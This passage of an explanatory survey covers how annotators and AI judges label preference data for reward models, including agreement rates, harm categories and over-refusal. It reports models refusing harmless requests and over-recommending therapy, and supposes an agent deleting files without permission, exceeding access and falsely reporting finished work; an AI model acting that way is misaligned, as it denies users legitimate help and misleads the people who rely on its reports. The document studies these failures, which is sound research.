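The drawback is that annotators need a shared understanding of each of the five scores. The table shows how far HelpSteer2's annotators agreed at different stages, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The last column gives each quality's correlation with helpfulness in the finished dataset.

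| Quality | Agreement at first | After improvements | After final filtering | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

The team made the instructions clearer, because annotators had been unsure, for example, whether coherence included consistency with earlier turns and how to judge helpfulness when the request was unclear. But it also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, kept only the three closest judgements of each answer, and dropped answers on which people still differed widely. In all, it excluded about half of the annotations. Some of the increase in agreement therefore came directly from throwing out disagreement. Readers can't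 tell from the final figures how many of the excluded annotators were careless and how many wanted something else from an answer.

The correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness scores also means that the correctness score adds little information beyond the helpfulness score. Annotators may have judged helpfulness mainly by whether the facts were right, or a good overall impression may have raised both scores.

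Written reasons can help show why an annotator preferred an answer. For example, a reason can reveal that the annotator chose the longer answer for a fact it contained rather than for its length. HelpSteer3's annotators justify each preference in 10 to 50 words. They also write 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each answer, without mentioning the other. However, an ordinary reward model does not learn from these written reasons.

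Some of Anthropic's annotators could also edit an answer. An edit shows what the annotator wanted, even if neither original answer came close. Bai and colleagues stored a comparison between the edited answer and its original version in place of the comparison between the two models' answers. As a result, the data doesn't record which of the two original answers the annotator preferred. Llama 3's data avoids this loss by ranking the edited answer and both originals. Edits affected less than 10% of the HH-RLHF data from the last phase of collection, when the option was available.

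### Where style is a criterion

Instructions on style are patchier than those on truth. Length gets the most attention. OpenAI told its contractors that overly long or rambling answers were less helpful. Anthropic suggested that its regular workers try asking for a very short or very thorough answer, and reward the model when it followed the request.

In a scored example from HelpSteer2's guidelines, a user supplies a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness. "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3, although both answers get full marks for correctness and coherence. Verbosity scores also depend on the request, so two answers of equal length can get different scores if one user asked for a single word and the other for an explanation.

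Formatting matters mainly when the user asks for a specific format. In another HelpSteer2 example, the user wants a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, with a plus sign before each item. The answer uses hyphens, runs to about 20 items and stops mid-word, but still gets 3 out of 4 for both helpfulness and correctness. HelpSteer3 adds a checkbox for awkward phrasing or formatting, and its coding annotators also consider whether a program has enough comments and follows the usual conventions.

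HelpSteer2's guidelines have no rule about unrequested headings, bold text or bullet points. The closest guidance is that a very long list usually counts as verbose. Annotators can therefore raise or lower a response's helpfulness rating depending on whether they find bullet points easier to read or irritating.

Anthropic's instructions include politeness and friendliness as criteria. OpenAI's contractors had to mark answers that would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, which presumably favoured a similar tone. In HelpSteer2, answers that contain swearing fail the safety check, and annotators score how difficult the vocabulary is. They don't score warmth or humour separately, so they can reward these qualities only through the overall rating.

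The developers agree more about directness. Bai and colleagues count irrelevant questions as a fault. OpenAI approves of a clarifying question when the request is too confusing, and HelpSteer2's guidelines note that asking one can be better than attempting the task immediately. Annotators still have to decide whether a request is clear enough to act on, and they may reasonably disagree.

Hedging is the hardest matter of style because it overlaps with truthfulness. Anthropic told its workers to look for more humility in answers to important or sensitive questions, along with a suggestion to consult an expert. But OpenAI's example about Hillary Clinton shows that hedging can mislead when the facts are not in doubt. Annotators therefore have to know how certain the facts are to judge whether an answer is too cautious or too confident. Ouyang and colleagues report that the finished InstructGPT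 sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions.

### Criteria for AI judges

Written criteria matter more for AI judges than for human annotators, who can ask a researcher what an instruction means. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge about 256,000 answers to 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. The researchers showed it four answers to a prompt at once so that it would apply the same standard to all of them.

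In UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues treat truthfulness and honesty as separate qualities. A truthful answer fits the facts and the prompt, while an honest one expresses uncertainty where the model lacks the relevant information. Ouyang and colleagues had avoided judging honesty because that would mean comparing a model's output with what it "believes", which nobody could observe. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts came with correct answers, which made it easier to judge whether a model's expressed confidence matched its accuracy. This still measures the confidence of the wording rather than anything inside the model.

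To score how well an answer follows instructions, the judge identifies the goal of the task and any restrictions, such as a format or style. An answer gets 1 if it is irrelevant, 3 if it meets only the goal or only the restrictions, and 5 if it meets every requirement.

A printed example shows how GPT-4 applied them. A user asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. One model recommends, in two sentences, taking it in the morning or afternoon and talking to a healthcare professional. GPT-4 gives this answer 3 out of 5, partly because it lacks detail. A longer answer gets 4, with a comment that it too could be more detailed. Llama 2's answer, which has an opening greeting, four numbered guidelines and two closing notes, gets 5.

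GPT-4 seems to have treated completeness as part of the instruction, although the criteria don't mention detail and the user only asked for a consensus. In HelpSteer2's example about the pop song, by contrast, the single word beat the full sentence. These are just two examples, and a question about vitamins allows for more explanation than a yes-or-no question. Still, when criteria are short, an AI judge can apply its own preferences, just as people can.

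Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 criticise each answer separately, as a teacher would, and give it an overall score from 1 to 10. They compared a reward model trained on the average of the four separate scores with one trained on the overall score, adding human-labelled data to both. On a set of human comparisons of answers researched on the web, the model trained on average scores chose the same answer as the annotators in 65.2% of cases, and the model trained on overall scores did so in 62.0%. On three other sets, the two models were within one percentage point of each other.

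This is mild evidence for separate scores, but seeing the alternatives may have helped as much as splitting up the criteria. GPT-4 saw four answers together when it gave the separate scores but only one at a time when it gave the overall score. A reward model trained only on the separate scores predicted the human choice in 66.8% of pairs on average over the four sets, so GPT-4's criteria overlap with people's preferences, though far from perfectly.

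Instructions for writing answers can also become criteria for judging them. Cui and colleagues wrote short principles to vary the behavior of the models that answered the prompts. One told a model to be honest about whether it knew the answer, and another called for accurate and relevant information. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) includes a prompt that gives an AI judge criteria in the same wording. The judge compares two answers on each quality separately, so one answer can win on honesty and the other on helpfulness.

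A judge can be asked to predict other people's preferences instead of applying a standard of quality. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt in which the model predicts which of two Reddit answers readers are more likely to upvote. According to the prompt, people vote for interesting or entertaining answers as well as helpful ones, so the model should choose a funny answer over a useful one if it predicts that readers would too.

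Ai2 relied on an AI judge for Tülu 3, but Nvidia continued to use people. One reason is that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to train competing models. The HelpSteer3 paper also argues that a dataset can be no more accurate than its judge. On the benchmark it cites, GPT-4 picked the better answer 86.0% of the time, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer judges may well do better. The paper also noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although they had access to the strongest models. HelpSteer3's annotators could use a search engine to check facts, but they could not use a language model.

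### One pair of answers under three sets of instructions

Another invented pair about a full laptop disk illustrates how much these differences matter for a single label. The user writes, "My disk is almost full. What should I delete?"

The long answer reads, "Open your Downloads folder and sort it by size. Old installers and films you've already watched can go. Then empty the bin. This frees 30% of the disk for the average user." The short answer reads, "Delete large files you no longer need, then empty the bin." The advice in both is sound, but the 30% figure is made up.

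Under InstructGPT's evaluation instructions, the long answer ranks higher. Truthfulness normally comes before helpfulness, which would favor the short answer, but an exception applies here. The long answer is much more helpful, since it tells the user where to look and what to look for. Its false figure is a small error that doesn't affect the advice, and tidying a disk is not a high-stakes subject.

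Under Anthropic's expanded instructions, workers must not reward invented statistics, and there is no exception for small ones. They should therefore choose the short answer over the long one with the invented figure. A worker who doesn't check the figure might still choose the long answer.

Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, annotators score each answer instead of choosing between them. The made-up figure limits the long answer to 2 for correctness, while the short answer can get 3 because it leaves things out but contains nothing false. The long answer deserves the higher score for helpfulness. The table gives plausible scores and combines them using the weights for the Llama 3 reward model.

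| Quality | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 3 | 2 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| Verbosity | −0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **5.10** | **5.65** |

The long answer wins on helpfulness, which is supposed to be the overall rating, but the short one wins on the weighted total. The label therefore depends on which score the developer chooses after the annotators have finished. This kind of split is probably uncommon, because helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise and fall together in HelpSteer2. An annotator who noticed the false figure might have given the long answer a lower helpfulness rating too.

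InstructGPT's evaluation instructions would instead favour the short answer if the long answer's last sentence were, "Don't worry about mistakes, because you can always get files back after emptying the bin." That is false, and the error is no longer slight, because a user who believes it could lose something important. Contractors labelling the training data, who put helpfulness first, might still have preferred the long answer for its practical steps.

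### Requests that annotators skip

Some instructions determine which requests get labeled. HelpSteer2's annotators skipped requests that involved writing or understanding non-trivial code, because they lacked the expertise to judge the answers. HelpSteer3 brought in software engineers for these requests, but its guidelines list more exclusions. Annotators must flag a task and leave it unrated if it needs information from after July 2024, asks for medical, legal or financial advice, or calls for an answer of more than 2,000 words.

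Annotators must also skip tasks that are "beyond model capability". These include opening a web page, finding out today's date, and working with files or software on the computer that runs the model. One example is a request to display the contents of a system file. Annotators would presumably also skip a request to clear out old files from a laptop, so they would never compare an assistant that checks with the user first with one that starts deleting.

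In some answers in Anthropic's data, the assistant claimed it would look something up or ask a colleague. Anthropic instructed workers not to reward these claims, because the assistant could do neither. That was the right label for a model without tools. If an assistant can search the web, a claim that it will look something up may be true, and an annotator would need to see its tool calls to know. HH-RLHF contains no tool calls, so a reward model trained on it can learn that such claims are bad but not how to tell a true one from a false one.

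## What annotators are told about harm

A detailed, accurate answer to a dangerous request can be both the most helpful and the most harmful. Developers therefore often collect judgements of harm separately, with different prompts and instructions. Annotators who judge helpfulness mostly ask for things a user might want, while those who judge harm try to get harmful responses from the model, a practice called red-teaming.

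### HH-RLHF: choosing the worse reply

In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, workers chose the *more* harmful of two replies, so training has to treat the other reply as the better one. Bai and colleagues used this design so that workers could pursue an attack as far as it would go. They also tried asking for the less harmful reply, but some workers found it confusing to reward good behaviour while trying to provoke bad, and this often led to errors.

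The researchers told workers little about what harm means. They had two kinds of reply in mind: help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, and toxic language. Otherwise, as with helpfulness, they let workers use their own judgement. They also warned workers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

About 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons are between replies from an early model that had not yet been through RLHF. In the last phase, Anthropic collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from its tuned models and none on harm. The dataset therefore contains few examples of a well-trained model handling a harmful request.

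### Llama 2: separate guidelines and a separate reward model

Meta gave its annotators more direction. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the annotators wrote each provocative prompt by combining a type of risk with a style of attack. The risks were criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity (including self-harm and eating disorders), and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law. The styles included false premises, role play, misspellings and appeals to authority.

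The guidelines also describe a good reply. It should deal with any immediate danger, then explain the risks to the user, then give further information if possible. Annotators chose the safer of two replies under these guidelines, and each pair also received a safety label:

- In 18% of pairs, the preferred reply was safe and the other was not.
- In 47%, both were safe.
- In 35%, both were unsafe.

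Meta left out any pair in which an annotator preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it assumed that people would also prefer the safer reply. In 82% of the remaining pairs, both replies have the same safety label, so the label can't explain the annotator's choice. Both replies are unsafe in 35% of the remaining pairs, and from these the reward model learns to score one unsafe reply above another.

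On the safety test set, Meta's safety reward model agreed with annotators in 94.3% of the pairs where they considered one reply significantly better, but in only 55.3% of the pairs they rated closest.

Meta tagged some prompts as risky. During reinforcement learning, it used this model's safety score for replies to those prompts and for any other reply that scored below 0.15. For the rest, it used the helpfulness model's score. On the test set, 89% of the replies below this threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe replies scored above it, so the safety score would be used for those only if their prompts were tagged.

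In one of Meta's examples, a reply that explains how a type of investment fraud works scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward is based on the safety score if the prompt has a tag, and on the helpfulness score otherwise, because 0.21 is above the safety threshold.

### BeaverTails: sorting before ranking

Annotators for *BeaverTails*, a dataset from Peking University (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), decide whether an answer is safe before they compare it with others. Many of the prompts come from the opening messages of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, and a small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote several answers to each prompt. The larger release covers 16,851 prompts and 99,734 distinct answers, with an average of 3.34 annotations per answer.

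Annotators first read the question and answer together and check them against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to child abuse. The pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any category. A harmful question can still be part of a safe pair if the answer removes the risk. An answer that agrees with a bigoted claim makes the pair unsafe because it fails to rebut the claim.

Under the instructions, false information counts as harm only if it concerns personal safety, the law or morality. Annotators should therefore label a wrong account of an election safe, but wrong advice about how much salt a person can eat unsafe. Strong opinions on political controversies also count as unsafe. The assistant must not disclose private details, even if the user claims to be a relative.

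Annotators then rank the answers to each prompt twice, with the safety labels visible. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come above every unsafe one. A flat refusal is safe, but an answer that adds advice, facts or the legal position ranks higher. In the helpfulness ranking, annotators ignore safety, law, morality and even correctness. If a user asks for help with a crime, the more detailed and practical plan ranks higher.

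### Why the yes-or-no label is steadier

In the larger release, annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, on helpfulness 62.39% of the time, and on harmlessness 60.91% of the time.

Chance agreement is about the same for both tasks, so it doesn't explain the gap. About 55% of the safety labels are "unsafe", so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 51% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time, assuming that the ranking figures count agreement on pairs. Agreement on the safety label is therefore well above chance, while agreement on the rankings is only about ten points above it.

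Annotators agreed on helpfulness rankings almost as rarely as on harm rankings, so harm itself isn't the main difficulty. The ranking tasks are less well defined than the safety label, for which annotators answer 14 questions with definitions and examples. To rank two answers of similar safety, they have to weigh evidence, neutrality, balance, legal risk and clear wording, without being told which matters most. If they still can't decide, they are asked to use their best judgement. The rule that safe answers come first settles the easy cases, so most of the disagreement is probably about pairs with the same label, such as two polite refusals.

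Ji and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a *cost model*, which gives harmful answers high scores, on both kinds of judgement. The model correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe in 95.62% of test cases, but correctly predicted the harmlessness ranking in only 74.37%.

In the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and the researchers rejected every batch. People disagreed about whether a false answer was harmful and how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control. After the researchers introduced the separate safety check, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

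Some of this consistency comes from selection and training. The annotation company chose 70 people from about 200 candidates. To be chosen, they had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The label is therefore a fairly reliable record of the researchers' definition of harm, but other people might define it differently. The paper acknowledges that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds.

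### PKU-SafeRLHF: adding severity

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish an insult from a plan for mass murder. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extends the BeaverTails approach to 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is brief, affects individuals and can be put right without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and recovery takes national or international resources.

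People and AI models together annotated 265,000 question-answer pairs, which the researchers say made the labels more consistent. The harm categories still overlap. For example, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. A classifier trained on the labels separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, but it found only 47% of the pairs with minor harm.

Language models wrote at least 77.6% of the prompts for this dataset. The researchers gave the main prompt-writing model guidelines for one harm category at a time and asked for a minor, a moderate and a severe version. A type of harm outside these categories is therefore unlikely to appear in the prompts, so annotators will seldom have the chance to judge it.

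### Written principles in place of annotators

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* starts with a model tuned only on human judgements of helpfulness and uses a language model to judge harm. The developers write a list of principles. The model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, an AI judge reads a request, two new answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices replace the harm labels from red-teaming workers in the reward model's training data, while the helpfulness labels still come from people.

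When an AI judge labels the data, developers can change a principle and relabel without retraining annotators, and far fewer people have to read upsetting text. But the labels depend heavily on how the judge's instructions are worded. The harm prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* asks whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without care. The judge replies yes or no.

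*AMoPO* (2025), a paper on tuning a model for several qualities at once, includes a stricter harm test with GPT-4o as the judge. A response fails if it promotes illegal activity or contains a single curse word. The template begins with an instruction to assess how well the response shows an understanding of the task's goals and restrictions. This has little to do with harm and looks like a leftover from a template for judging how well an answer follows instructions.

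### Refusing too much and too little

Bai and colleagues found that models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. But earlier in the project, many models trained on both gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure.

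The researchers blame this on the rule that workers choose the more harmful reply, since each conversation then continued from that reply. So the data contained many examples of what to avoid and very few of a skilful response to a harmful request. A model could score extremely well on harmlessness by saying it couldn't answer, which is much easier to learn than being helpful.

Bai and colleagues would have preferred what they call a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. For the time being, they reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They recommended that other developers let annotators choose the better reply. The BeaverTails instructions do this, and also rank a refusal with useful guidance above one without it.

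Meta measured unnecessary refusals as it increased the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000 examples, keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed. Safety scores improved and average helpfulness scores barely moved. The share of ordinary prompts that the model refused unnecessarily rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or eight cases. On 210 prompts that Meta wrote to sound dangerous, the share rose from 15% to 27%. For example, the model refused to give a recipe for a Christmas sweet because its name is also a slang word for a drug.

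An average over ordinary prompts can therefore hide unnecessary refusals. These refusals most affect people whose legitimate questions contain alarming words, who may include nurses, novelists and demolition workers. Annotators with no instructions about harm can push a model to refuse less, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do when they vote against refusals.

### One combined label or two

An annotator who gives a single overall label has to decide how much risk to accept for a helpful answer, and the data doesn't show how they decided. When annotators label helpfulness and harm separately, as in HH-RLHF, the developer decides how to trade one off against the other.

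BeaverTails makes this easier because its cost scores have a fixed zero, which ordinary reward scores lack. To train the cost model, Ji and colleagues add a term to the usual pairwise loss:

−log sigmoid(s × C(A))

Here C(A) is the cost of answer A, and s is +1 if annotators labelled the answer unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. For a safe answer, a cost of −1.2 gives a loss of 0.26, and a cost of +1.2 gives 1.46. Training therefore pushes safe answers below zero and unsafe ones above it. The chat model is then tuned to increase

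reward − λ × cost

where λ, which can't be negative, sets the weight of the cost and adjusts during training. It rises while the average cost is above zero and falls when the average is below zero.

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky request has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1.5, while a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. If an answer's score is its reward minus λ times its cost, the detailed answer scores higher when λ is 0 (2 to 1), the two tie at 0.4, and the cautious answer scores higher at 1 (2 to 0.5). With a single label covering both helpfulness and harm, annotators would have weighed the two themselves, and probably not all in the same way.

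Both Peking University datasets give some evidence for separate labels. The table shows how often a judge preferred the tuned model's answers to those of the same model before tuning.

| Starting model | Data | Helpfulness, combined label | Helpfulness, two labels | Harmlessness, combined label | Harmlessness, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | BeaverTails | 65.07% | 85.57% | 68.64% | 82.57% |
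| Alpaca1 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on two labels did better in every comparison, though their advantage was much smaller in the later dataset. They also used the method with an adjustable λ, while the others used ordinary RLHF. GPT-4 judged the BeaverTails comparison and was instructed to put harmlessness first. The results support combining separate labels with a method designed for them, but they don't show how much the labels contribute on their own.

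### Judging the output instead of the request

With either kind of label, a developer still has to decide what a safe answer to an ambiguous request looks like. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI had traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. This works for openly malicious requests but works badly in biology or computer security, where the same question may come from a student or an attacker, and a general answer may be safe even if a detailed one isn't.

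With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced what it calls safe-completions, a training approach that focuses on whether the *output* is safe and aims for the most helpful answer the safety policy allows. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, uses a question about igniting fireworks as an example, because the answer could help with a public display or with a bomb.

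OpenAI tested its own method by comparing GPT-5's reasoning model with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. It reports that the GPT-5 model was safer, especially on ambiguous requests, and considerably more helpful, and that its remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in other ways too, but OpenAI says its controlled experiments gave similar results.

Other researchers still collect judgements of requests. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators saw only a user's prompt, wrote one sentence about what the user probably intended, and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers set no threshold for the two uncertain middle ratings. These labels can help a classifier screen incoming messages, but they contain no judgement of the assistant's reply.

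### Testing the categories against three actions

An assistant with access to a user's laptop might delete files or use a password without permission, or report that it has finished a job when it hasn't. The table shows whether the 14 BeaverTails categories cover these actions, based on the published definitions and the notes for annotators. "Words only" means that the definition covers only statements or other content.

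| Category | Words only? | Deleting data without permission | Exceeding granted access | Misreporting finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, offensive language | Yes | No | No | No |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | No | No | No | No |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | No | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
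| Privacy violation | No | No | Yes, if the data are personal | No |
| Drugs, weapons, banned substances | No | No | No | No |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | Yes | No | No | No |
| Controversial topics, politics | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| Terrorism, organised crime | No | No | No | No |
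| Self-harm | No | No | No | No |
| Animal abuse | No | No | No | No |
| Child abuse | No | No | No | No |

Nine categories fit none of the three actions. Of the three, exceeding access fits the remaining categories best, because the notes list hacking under property crime and the privacy definition mentions unauthorised access to personal data. Deletion is harder to place. The property crime category is about taking things, although an annotator might extend it to destroying them, and the discrimination category applies only if the deletion violates somebody's rights.

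Non-violent unethical behaviour is the only category that clearly fits all three. It covers anything morally wrong that doesn't involve violence, such as lying and betraying trust. But an assistant that deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstood the request has arguably made a mistake rather than acted unethically.

Only four definitions are limited to words, so the wording of the categories isn't the main obstacle. The other ten mention conduct, but annotators applied them to written questions and answers from a model without tools. The conduct is therefore almost always the user's or someone else's, and the assistant is at fault for encouraging or explaining it. For example, an answer that teaches someone to break into an account is unsafe under the hacking rule, but no annotator saw an assistant break into one itself.

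Other lists give similar results. The names of the 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF suggest that cybercrime could cover unauthorised access and perhaps deletion, privacy violation could cover access to personal data, and white-collar crime might cover a false report to a client. No category name refers to lying. The severity levels would be useful for rating actions because they reflect whether the harm can be undone. For example, a file in the bin is much easier to recover than one that has been erased.

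Meta's annotators had to avoid sexually explicit content and content that would "promote or enable" crime, danger or abuse. The rule on crime could cover unauthorised access, but unqualified advice, one of Meta's three types of risk, concerns only what an answer says. *R-Judge* (2024), which tests whether models recognise risks in the behaviour of AI agents, lists the categories for Meta's Llama Guard safety classifiers. The first version has six categories, and criminal planning is the closest to the three actions. The second has 11, including non-violent crimes and privacy, which could cover unauthorised access and some deletions. *R-Judge* suggests that the longer list may largely explain why the second version did better on its test.

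An annotator who sees only the answer can't tell whether a report such as "I've deleted the old files and kept everything else" is true. The BeaverTails instructions also exclude correctness from the helpfulness ranking and include it in the harmlessness ranking only where law, morality or personal safety is involved. A confident false report about deleting files could therefore come first in both rankings.

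Newer work also focuses on wording. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses data from BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, and its instructions for an AI judge define profanity, violence and general harm by what the assistant's last message contains. If an assistant deletes a folder it was told to leave alone and then writes, "All done, your disk has plenty of space again," the last message contains nothing harmful.

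## What the labels turn out to reward

Two annotators who follow the same instructions often choose different answers, as the agreement rate of about 73% among InstructGPT's contractors shows.

People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, so the true rate could be ten points higher or lower. Slight preferences were especially unreliable, and the researchers tested their models only on pairs where a participant had called one answer much better.

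Small changes in wording can also change ratings substantially. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators whose ratings of two requests with the same meaning differ by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding boron control systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical terms. The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that people sometimes form a judgement on the spot from whichever words stand out.

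### How disagreement limits a reward model

A reward model can't predict a label that depends on which annotator happened to see the pair. Suppose 80% of annotators would choose answer A. A model that always picks the more popular answer matches a random annotator's label 80% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing who the annotator is. Two random annotators agree less often than that, because they must both choose A or both choose B:

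0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Agreement of 68% can therefore allow an accuracy of 80%, but only if every pair is equally contentious. If annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy is no higher than the agreement rate. For an agreement rate of a, the limit lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For InstructGPT's 73%, this gives a limit somewhere between 73% and 84%.

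Some papers treat the agreement rate as the limit on a model's accuracy, which sets the limit too low. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, most often on law and least often on the arts. The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound. Because its model reaches 65.68%, it attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But the limit for predicting one expert's choice could be as high as 83%, in which case the model has more room to improve than the paper suggests.

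*TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel plans, assumes that each comparison has a correct label and that annotators make random mistakes. If so, annotators who agree 71.7% of the time when choosing among three labels are each right about 84% of the time. The same assumptions correctly predict how often all three annotators agree, which gives them some support. They seem less suitable for questions of taste, where the minority may simply want something else.

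A known limit on accuracy also helps to detect mistakes. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs with five raters per pair, compares each rater with the panel and finds an average accuracy of 74.1%. It treats a model's accuracy above 78% as a probable sign that test labels have leaked into training.

These limits apply to individual labels. A reward model can still learn which answer most people prefer, because random disagreement largely cancels out over many records. But habits that most annotators share remain in the data, even if no instruction mentions them.

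### Finding preferences without listing them first

Researchers used to look for such habits by choosing one in advance, like a preference for long answers, and measuring it. Movva and colleagues instead used a method that finds candidate habits in the data. They applied it to seven datasets and focused on five: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM and the Reddit comparisons.

The method first converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the answer's meaning. It then subtracts B's embedding from A's. The result represents how the answers differ, but none of its numbers has an obvious meaning.

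They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from only a few active features. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does. Allowing more features mostly produced near-duplicates and did not improve predictions.

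Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller version of GPT-5 tests the description on 300 other pairs by choosing the answer in each pair that fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these choices correlate significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features pass in an average dataset.

So far the method has not used the labels, so the surviving features describe the measurable preferences. To find the expressed ones, the researchers fit a separate regression for each feature:

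P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + β × z + γ × d)

Here z is the feature's value, d is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the label among pairs with the same difference in word count. If β is 0.5, an increase of one standard deviation in z multiplies the odds of A winning by 1.65, which would raise a 50% chance to 62%. Movva and colleagues also convert each coefficient into an average change in win rate, which is easier to compare.

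The researchers tested how much the features capture by predicting the labels from all of a dataset's features together and comparing the accuracy with that of a reward model trained on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the prediction for A is higher in a pair that A won than in a pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Dataset | AUC, sparse features | AUC, reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
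|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

A few readable features therefore explain nearly everything the reward model can predict about Arena votes, but less than a third of what it can predict about HH-RLHF. The findings for HH-RLHF may be correct, but they leave most of its labels unexplained.

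Some of Community Alignment's annotators wrote down why they chose an answer, and the method never used these explanations. An AI judge found that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four most active features in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

### What annotators favour in each dataset

The table shows some of the features that Movva and colleagues found. The change in win rate is in percentage points, after controlling for length.

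| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses Markdown headings, lists or bold | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role play | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
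| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 | 24% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 | 15% |
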